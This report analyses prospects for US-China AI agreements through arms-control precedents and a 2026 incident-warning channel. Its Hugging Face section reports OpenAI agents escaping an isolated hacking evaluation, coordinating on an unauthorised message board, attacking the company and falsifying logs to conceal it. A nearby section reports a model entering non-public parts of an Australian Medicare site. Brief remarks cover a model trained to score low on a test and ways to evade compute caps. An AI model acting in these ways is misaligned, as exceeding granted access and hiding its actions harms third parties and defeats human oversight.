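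Vaynman's two papers explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites had little to do with it, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on the physical differences between the rockets. For AI, the first explanation suggests that rivals should invest in better sensors, and the second that keeping military AI physically separate from civilian AI would help more.

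The main finding is plausible, but five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves. They also left out components and means of production. In their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but exclude them partly because states had little reason to limit them. The data therefore contain no direct precedent for limits on the computing power behind AI.

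### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail. An army and a software company can use the same weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds to an input. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that one model can produce legal documents and then fraudulent emails, with no change that an inspector could find. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.) Labeling a model civilian therefore proves little, because a government could do so truthfully and give the model to its army the next day.

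Data centres have a similar problem because one cluster of chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading developer organises its work. Inspectors might also learn which security systems protect the site, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns.

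Companies also have secrets to protect. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes from this that inspectors should visit only the largest AI clusters, under rules designed to protect trade secrets.

Coe and Vaynman expected better sensors to make arms control easier, but Daley doubts that this will work so simply for AI. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in a laboratory's records can also work out the laboratory's schedule, and a rival can store the records and analyse them again later with better software. A state that fears this will hand over less data, so the other side will be less sure that it is complying and will demand more access. Daley's argument can't be tested because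 no AI inspection regime exists, but it follows closely from the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

One way around the dead zone is to govern behaviour instead of capabilities, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest. To verify a ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for instance, states would need evidence of attacks but would not have to inspect the models. However, they could respond only after the damage was done.

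States could also limit civilian and military uses alike. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have looked for any vehicle factory without working out whom it supplied, but the ban would have done enormous economic damage. A cap on training is a milder version of this. It applies to every model above a certain size, so a monitor doesn't need to know what the model is for, but both countries give up some civilian benefits.

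A more modest option, recommended in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to build AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that a monitor would see fewer unrelated secrets. This would separate civilian AI from military AI roughly as silos separated missiles from civilian rockets, but only if the armed forces didn't run their own work in the civilian data centres.

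### Does it help that so few firms are involved?

Very few organisations make frontier AI, unlike most traded goods. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by the student Charlie Andrade, contrasts AI with the trade war. Between 2017 and 2024 China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as firms moved their sourcing to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Andrade counts about 50,000 exporters on the Chinese side of the trade war, but perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries that make frontier AI, whose chief executives a government can summon by name. He argues that firms can avoid a tariff by sending goods through a third country, but can't avoid a shared specification for measuring dangerous capabilities in the same way.

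This is a good argument about whether governments can control their own companies, but it is less helpful on whether they can trust each other. If Beijing and Washington both want a rule to work, they can enforce it much more easily on twenty firms than on 50,000. But if one of them wants to cheat, it needs only a few firms to cooperate, and close ties between those firms and the state, which Andrade regards as an advantage, would make cheating easier to organise.

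Concentration also gives a rival fewer sites to watch, and their heavy electricity use makes them easier to find. But each site holds more secrets, which an inspection could expose.

Sources disagree about how high the barriers to entry are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates them as low for AI and very high for nuclear weapons. Andrade thinks the group of developers is small now but expects that to change, partly because developers publish the weights of powerful models, which anyone can then run privately. Both views make sense if we separate making a model from using it. Training at the frontier takes thousands of advanced chips, whereas running a published model takes far fewer. The small number of firms should therefore help much more with provisions on training and testing new models than with provisions on the use of models already in circulation.

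### Five questions for any provision

The theory of cooperation and the research on dual-use technology lead to five questions about any provision:

1. How much does a state lose if the other side cheats?
2. How fast does the loss arrive?
3. Can the state see cheating without either side exposing secrets?
4. Can it tell what the provision forbids from what it permits?
5. Would each side comply anyway, for its own reasons?

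The questions about the size and speed of the loss come from the theory of cooperation, and those about secrets and about telling forbidden from permitted conduct come from work on arms control. Self-interest in complying can make up for bad answers to all the other questions, since a state doesn't need to catch a rival that has no wish to cheat. But a provision both sides would follow anyway may not change what either does.

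A shared test format and a cap on training give nearly opposite answers:

| | Shared test format | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the other side cheats | Small | Possibly very large |
| Speed of the loss | Slow | Possibly faster than a response |
| Seeing cheating without exposing secrets | Fairly easy for released models | Hard |
| Telling forbidden from permitted | Easy | Clear on paper, harder in practice |
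| Compliance for its own reasons | Likely | Doubtful |

Suppose the United States and China agree on how developers should measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and on how to report the score. This looks much more like a coordination problem than an arms agreement, because each side has its own reasons to use the format even if the other cheats. If China reported false scores, the United States would have worse information about Chinese models, but it could still test its own models and any Chinese model it can download. It could not test unreleased models this way, and a developer might train a model to score low on the test. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that tests have to work across borders because AI services do, and expects cooperation on them to be largely technical.

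A cap on training looks more like arms control. A state that stopped at the limit while its rival continued could fall behind economically and militarily, perhaps permanently. Nobody knows how long such a lead would last, and Daley thinks a country expecting a permanent one would have no incentive to join even a system for monitoring training. A violation also has to be discovered early, because an inspector can't undo it after the developer has finished and copied the model.

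Large training runs are conspicuous because they need many chips and a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite images and suppliers' records could help find undeclared clusters, but that a well-hidden one might escape detection. Monitors would also have to account for dual-use equipment across a whole country, a problem that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds in nuclear arms control too.

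A cap on the computing power used to train a model may not prevent the abilities it is meant to prevent, even though a numerical line between forbidden and permitted runs seems to solve the problem of distinguishability. A developer could split one run among several sites, use more efficient methods to reach those abilities below the limit, or improve a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A monitor might then find that everyone had obeyed the cap and that it no longer limited those abilities.

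Changing a provision's wording can change some of these answers. Daley's own proposal requires each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but doesn't limit their size. An honest side would then lose less if the other cheated, because it could keep training. But checking for undeclared runs would take much the same information as enforcing a cap, so requiring notice would still carry much of the risk of exposing secrets.

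## What did past arms control agreements achieve?

The best evidence on how rivals handle security promises comes from agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, several of which were signed and later collapsed. The 1963 test ban took eight years to negotiate and covered only the tests that other countries could detect from outside the testing country.

### The 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The blast was almost twice as powerful as predicted, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Talks on a test ban began the next year, and verification became the main obstacle, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

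A nuclear test in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, while an underground test mostly produces tremors like those of an earthquake. In 1958, experts from eight countries designed a network of up to 180 land stations and ten ships to detect explosions. They concluded that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors. New American data then showed that the experts had overestimated how well their methods could tell a bomb from an earthquake.

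The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year. The United States lowered its demand to seven, and the talks stalled there. A compromise on the number would still have left disagreements about how large an area an inspector could search, who would sit on the teams and which tremors would justify a visit.

While they argued over a treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, relying on public statements instead of inspectors. The Soviet Union said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not. On 30 August 1961 it announced that it would resume, although neither the United States nor Britain had, and it exploded a bomb two days later. France, which had made no such promise, had tested four times by then, and the Soviet Union had complained about it. A test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet leaders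 had almost certainly decided to resume well before they announced it. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet explosion.

In July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, an idea he had rejected a year earlier when the Americans and British suggested it. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty within ten days. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side thought its own instruments could detect violations. It also covers peaceful explosions, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests without extra controls. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread debris beyond the testing country's borders.

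The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force. None of its three original parties has resumed testing in the atmosphere, though some of their underground tests leaked debris. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. EBSCO notes that underground testing increased after 1963. The Nuclear Museum credits the treaty with reducing fallout and with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, since underground tests cost more, but quotes the historian Richard Rhodes's view that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race. The two superpowers stopped the tests whose fallout harmed them both, but they kept competing.

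### Missiles that satellites could count

Nine years later, in May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the superpowers, one limiting offensive missiles and one limiting defences against them. The two countries again chose to limit things they could watch from outside. Each would check the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

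The agreement on offensive missiles, called the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for long-range land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |

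The United States accepted lower missile limits than the Soviet Union partly because a freeze would stop only the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967. The United States also had more long-range bombers and was fitting each of its missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets.

The SALT I freeze on missile launchers put no limit on warheads. Satellites can count silos, but they can't see how many warheads are on the missile inside. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the missing limit to a delay in opening the talks, during which the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. That lead gave the United States little reason to agree to a ban. Both sides kept adding warheads under the freeze, which badly reduced its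 value. After the freeze expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, on the theory that each side would otherwise build more missiles to get past the other's interceptors. It allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty also restricted large radars, because a nationwide defence would need them and they take years to build. Early-warning radars had to be on the country's edge and face outward.

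In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior.

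The Soviet Union halted construction of the radar station in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began in May 1990. Arms Control Wonk (2019) reports that Shevardnadze had told the American secretary of state that it was an early-warning radar, built in the wrong place for convenience and to save money.

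A satellite photograph revealed the radar, but correcting the violation took seven years. Both governments could see the building, and they argued about what it was for. The violation also gave the Soviet Union no rapid military advantage, since one unfinished radar could not defend a country. The dispute finally ended because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty on strategic weapons and the Americans would not conclude one while the radar stood.

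The United States later ended the ABM Treaty by using its exit clause. It said in its notice, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces, that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and that it had to build missile defences. The treaty lapsed six months later, in June 2002. The United States withdrew because it wanted missile defences more than it wanted the limit on them, not because Russia had cheated.

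### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in the spring of 1972, has no provision for inspections. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a state is complying depends on its purpose, which satellite photographs can't show, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

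The United States took the risk partly because President Richard Nixon had already closed its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, having decided that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine developer. By most estimates, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 residents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

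The United States suspected a violation soon after the outbreak but could not prove one. The strongest evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits ended within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US government still alleges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

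It took fourteen years to detect the cheating, from the convention's entry into force in 1975 to Pasechnik's defection. In the game described earlier, a state that expects to hide its cheating for that long will cheat unless it values next year at least 95 percent as much as this one. The convention remains in force, and most of its members have probably complied with it. Attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly for the commercial reasons mentioned earlier.

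### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO (2019). The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but both states ended with none in that range.

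A total ban is also easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, inspectors who find one still have to count the rest to know whether the state has exceeded the limit.

According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the treaty introduced extensive on-site inspections and data exchanges, and the United States created an agency to carry them out. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, which had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one that looked similar from outside. They could X-ray part of the large canisters leaving the factory, enough to tell the two missiles apart but not to study the design. Soviet inspectors did the equivalent at a plant in Utah.

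Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, before the violation that led to the treaty's collapse. That violation involved a mobile cruise missile called the 9M729, which American officials first raised with Russia in May 2013. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until December 2017, and then said it complied with the treaty. Russia claimed that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, which inspectors cannot verify by examining its exterior. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly on the grounds that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles.

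The finding that Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes from NATO, one side in the dispute, though all its members endorsed it. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, recorded that the United States then test-fired two missiles the treaty would have barred. China, which had never joined the treaty, had been building such missiles all along, and American officials gave this as another reason to leave.

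Russia cheated when there were no inspections, but that doesn't prove that inspections had worked earlier or would have stopped it. Russia's interests had also changed, and Putin had complained publicly about the treaty in 2007. Inspectors at old Soviet missile sites might well have missed a new design tested elsewhere.

### Measuring each other's bombs

A small project from 1988 shows how rivals can settle a dispute about monitoring. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 neither had ratified it, because they couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion.

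The United States favoured measuring the size of nuclear tests with CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the bomb, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the blast. The method is accurate but requires foreigners at the test site. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance.

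The United States and the Soviet Union stopped arguing over the two measurement methods and tried both in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site while teams from both countries measured the explosion. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. An official told reporters that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to try out the instruments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. That probably made it easier to admit Soviet scientists, because there was no weapon experiment for them to observe.

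The visitors still gained new information. An American participant said his side had never before seen Soviet figures for the size of a test or Soviet geological samples. Some of this data was necessary because the type of rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground.

The experiment allowed the two governments to settle the inspection rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. By then, though, the treaty's limit prevented little that either side badly wanted to do. The experiment resolved a technical disagreement between governments that had already decided to cooperate, and it might have achieved nothing in 1983. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that nobody would have believed in the experiment even a year earlier.

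### Inspecting private factories

The agreements between the superpowers mostly involved government sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into private companies, so it is the closest precedent for inspecting a commercial AI developer.

Chemical plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and states declare the plants that handle them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that the plants' activities match the declarations.

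Companies feared losing recipes and production methods. The answer was managed access, a set of rules for letting an inspector in while hiding what is irrelevant to the convention. The host can:

- remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance, or a trace of one, is present;
- let inspectors pick a sample of buildings at random instead of opening them all;
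- in exceptional cases, admit only certain members of the team to a sensitive area.

A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspector's question another way. Suppose a pesticide maker won't show a reactor's control panel because the settings are secret. It might instead offer a swab from the outlet pipe, to be tested with an instrument that shows only whether the sample matches a banned agent. From a negative result, the inspector would learn that the reactor had not made nerve gas, but not how the pesticide is made.

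Managed access is meant to come close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspectors learn only whether the other side is cheating. It also needed the industry's support. Large chemical companies took part in trial inspections before the convention was finished and, unlike the drug companies, backed the result.

The convention's record is good but imperfect. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent and had destroyed it all, under OPCW supervision, by July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. Syria had not declared everything, and managed access alone can't get inspectors into an undeclared site. To reach one, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere on another's territory at short notice. In nearly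 thirty years no member appears to have done so, so managed access remains untested in the hardest case, a suspected site that the inspected state has not declared.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with on-site checks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Unlike SALT I, it counted warheads directly, with inspectors looking at individual missiles.

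The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States stopped sharing its data in response. For the treaty's last three years, both sides claimed to be staying within the limits, but American officials could no longer confirm Russian warhead numbers.

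New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no second extension. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China expanded its own.

Sources disagree about whether the United States and Russia had an informal understanding after New START expired. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant reported that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no formal limits, no tacit understandings and no negotiations. Any such deal left no public trace. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war survived because they don't limit weapons. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called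 the situation extremely dangerous and urged new talks.

### What recurs in these cases

In the important cases of cheating, discovery was only the start of a long dispute:

| Violation | How it came to light | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites, 1983 | The Soviet Union began demolition in 1990 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defector, 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 but never opened it fully |
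| 9M729 missile | American intelligence, raised in 2013 | The treaty collapsed in 2019 |

States accused of violations denied the facts or argued about definitions. They gave way only when they wanted something else more than the violation, as Gorbachev did. Russia had no such reason to give way in 2019. Better monitoring detects violations sooner, but it doesn't give the injured state a way to make the violator stop.

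Competition also moved to whatever an agreement left out. Nuclear testing went underground after 1963, and after 1972 the superpowers put more warheads on a frozen number of missiles. A cap on training compute could have the same effect.

A treaty can also fail without anyone cheating, and inspections cannot prevent that. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States lawfully withdrew, and New START ended when it expired, in both cases because Washington no longer thought the terms suited it.

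These lessons all come from agreements that governments managed to reach, which are a selected sample. Suppose two rivals consider twenty possible limits, sign the five that are easiest to check and keep four of them. The record would show 80 percent compliance but would provide very little evidence about the other fifteen. The measures that governments actually left out include a complete test ban in 1963 and a ban on multiple warheads in 1972, probably the two that would have slowed the arms race most. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, suggests that states may comply well because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them.

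The sample of violations also omits any that were never discovered. Without information from a defector, historians might still be unsure whether the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons.

Hard agreements are still possible. The INF Treaty required a great deal of both sides, and they complied for a quarter of a century. But it followed a change of leadership in Moscow that no negotiator had planned, so it is poor evidence that two governments would accept a well-designed AI treaty.

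### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Xi, Putin and Trump, issued a declaration in Shenzhen that was much weaker than the treaty. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints its four points in full. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth affirms that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

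The nuclear point in the peace declaration released by Trump, Xi and Putin contains no limits, inspections or timetable. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. States can hardly cheat on the nuclear point because it gives them nothing to violate, but for the same reason it doesn't restrain them.

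The United States, Russia and China would find it harder to agree on a limit than Washington and Moscow did alone. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. An equal ceiling at American and Russian levels would let China build more weapons, which Washington wants to prevent, while equal percentage cuts would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller. Russia also wants British and French weapons taken into account. Wang Yi said after the summit that the three countries would stay in touch at working level, but he gave no date for the dialogue.

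## Can rivals warn each other of AI incidents?

A state gives up much less by promising to warn a rival than by accepting a limit on its weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line through which one government tells the other of a dangerous AI event. Each side keeps all its models and chips, and a government that receives no warning is roughly as well off as it would have been without the channel.

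ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which say that the two countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither government promised to use the channel, or to answer when the other side uses it.

Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing agreed within a week, which suggests that it saw little risk in the idea. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry did not dispute a reporter's suggestion that such a narrow channel was closer to American thinking than to China's.

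In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were "establishing" a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). So the channel was apparently not working yet, and the words "promptly" and "serious" come from an American speech, not from the agreed text.

A week later, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, what the receiving side should do after an alert or how the two sides would protect the information they share, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, a session that English-language coverage does not mention. It described the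 channel as one for "major" incidents, a word that neither September text contains.

### What should trigger a warning?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Stan reported that the original American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security.

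Under Triolo's trigger, states would warn each other early about an escaped agent, but they could also send many messages about trivial intrusions. Under Chan's, they would send few messages, some of them only after the hospital had closed.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government won't announce its own attacks, but it might warn a rival about attacks by others, such as criminals using a model made by one of its companies. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

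A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and private companies run the models. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and that only then can they agree on which reports to share with each other.

Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to warning rival states. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, gave developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the state government, which does not conduct diplomacy with China. Chinese rules from the same year require much faster reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour for some operators, but they are aimed mainly at organisations that suffer an attack, rather than at developers whose agents have broken into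 someone else's network.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers to download. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and believed they were isolated. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

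OpenAI's technical report and the press coverage of it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish their findings |

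OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so a rule covering only harm across borders might not have required Washington to tell anyone. If Hugging Face had been Chinese, a duty to warn that began when the harm occurred would have started on 11 July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. If the duty had begun when the developer discovered its role, with one day to report, Beijing would have heard by 21 July. If the developer had been given fifteen days to report, as in California, Washington itself might not have heard until 4 August.

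Even under the one-day rule, the warning would have come at least five days after the victim knew of the attack. That would have been too late for it to be much use as an alarm, but Washington could still have used it to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and that OpenAI was containing the agents. For those five days, a Chinese company would have been investigating an intrusion by American software with no explanation from Washington. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

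Giving states the right to ask each other about incidents would have worked faster than requiring them to report incidents. On 16 July, Beijing could have sent Washington the technical traces of the intrusion and asked whether an American model was responsible. American officials would have needed to call only a handful of developers. OpenAI might still have needed days to answer, especially since, as VOA noted, the agents had falsified logs to hide what they did. An early warning based on those logs could have been wrong even if it was given in good faith.

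### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website during internal training and evaluation. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia learned of the intrusion only weeks later.

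Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it within days, so from a foreign warning it would have learned mainly who was responsible. In the Australian case, the government did not yet know that anything had happened, and a warning would have changed that. Hostility can't explain the weeks-long delay, because Australia is one of the United States' closest allies. A rival should therefore not expect prompt news merely because a channel exists.

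The choice of trigger also matters more here. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Medicare intrusion if the portal had been Chinese, but Chan's probably would not have, since nobody appears to have suffered serious harm. Even so, a government that found an American agent in its health ministry's computers might take it very seriously.

### Cold War warnings

Rivals have built warning systems before, with very different duties attached:

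| Agreement | What prompts a message | Is sending it a duty? | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, left undefined | No | Operators, for the heads of government |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents and unexplained warning signals that could lead to war | Yes | The hotline, if urgent |
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between ships or aircraft | Yes | Naval attachés |
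| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Yes | Named contact points and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| US-Soviet risk reduction centres, 1987 | Missile launches and, later, other treaty notices | Yes, for listed events | Permanent staff in both capitals |

The press often compares the AI channel to the 1963 hotline, a teleprinter link known as the "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. Each government promised to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. Operators tested the line every hour.

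President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. He told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not the reason for the flight, which the message gave them.

The 1971 accidents agreement is a closer model for AI. Each superpower had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they posed the same risk. Each state therefore had to report things it had seen but couldn't explain, as Beijing would have done in the imagined Hugging Face case.

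The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that shadowed, buzzed and occasionally hit each other. It set rules of behaviour and had the two navies exchange information about collisions. Their officers met every year to go through the complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Preventing these encounters was largely a coordination problem, and sailors handled it with little publicity.

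### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radioactivity that morning. Five months later, governments adopted the early notification convention.

The convention lists what a state must report, including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the general character of the release and the weather that will affect its spread. States must also name a contact point that is always available and, as far as reasonably practicable, respond promptly to requests for more information. Information given in confidence stays confidential. The United States and China are both parties, so they are already obliged to warn each other about accidents involving one kind of civilian technology.

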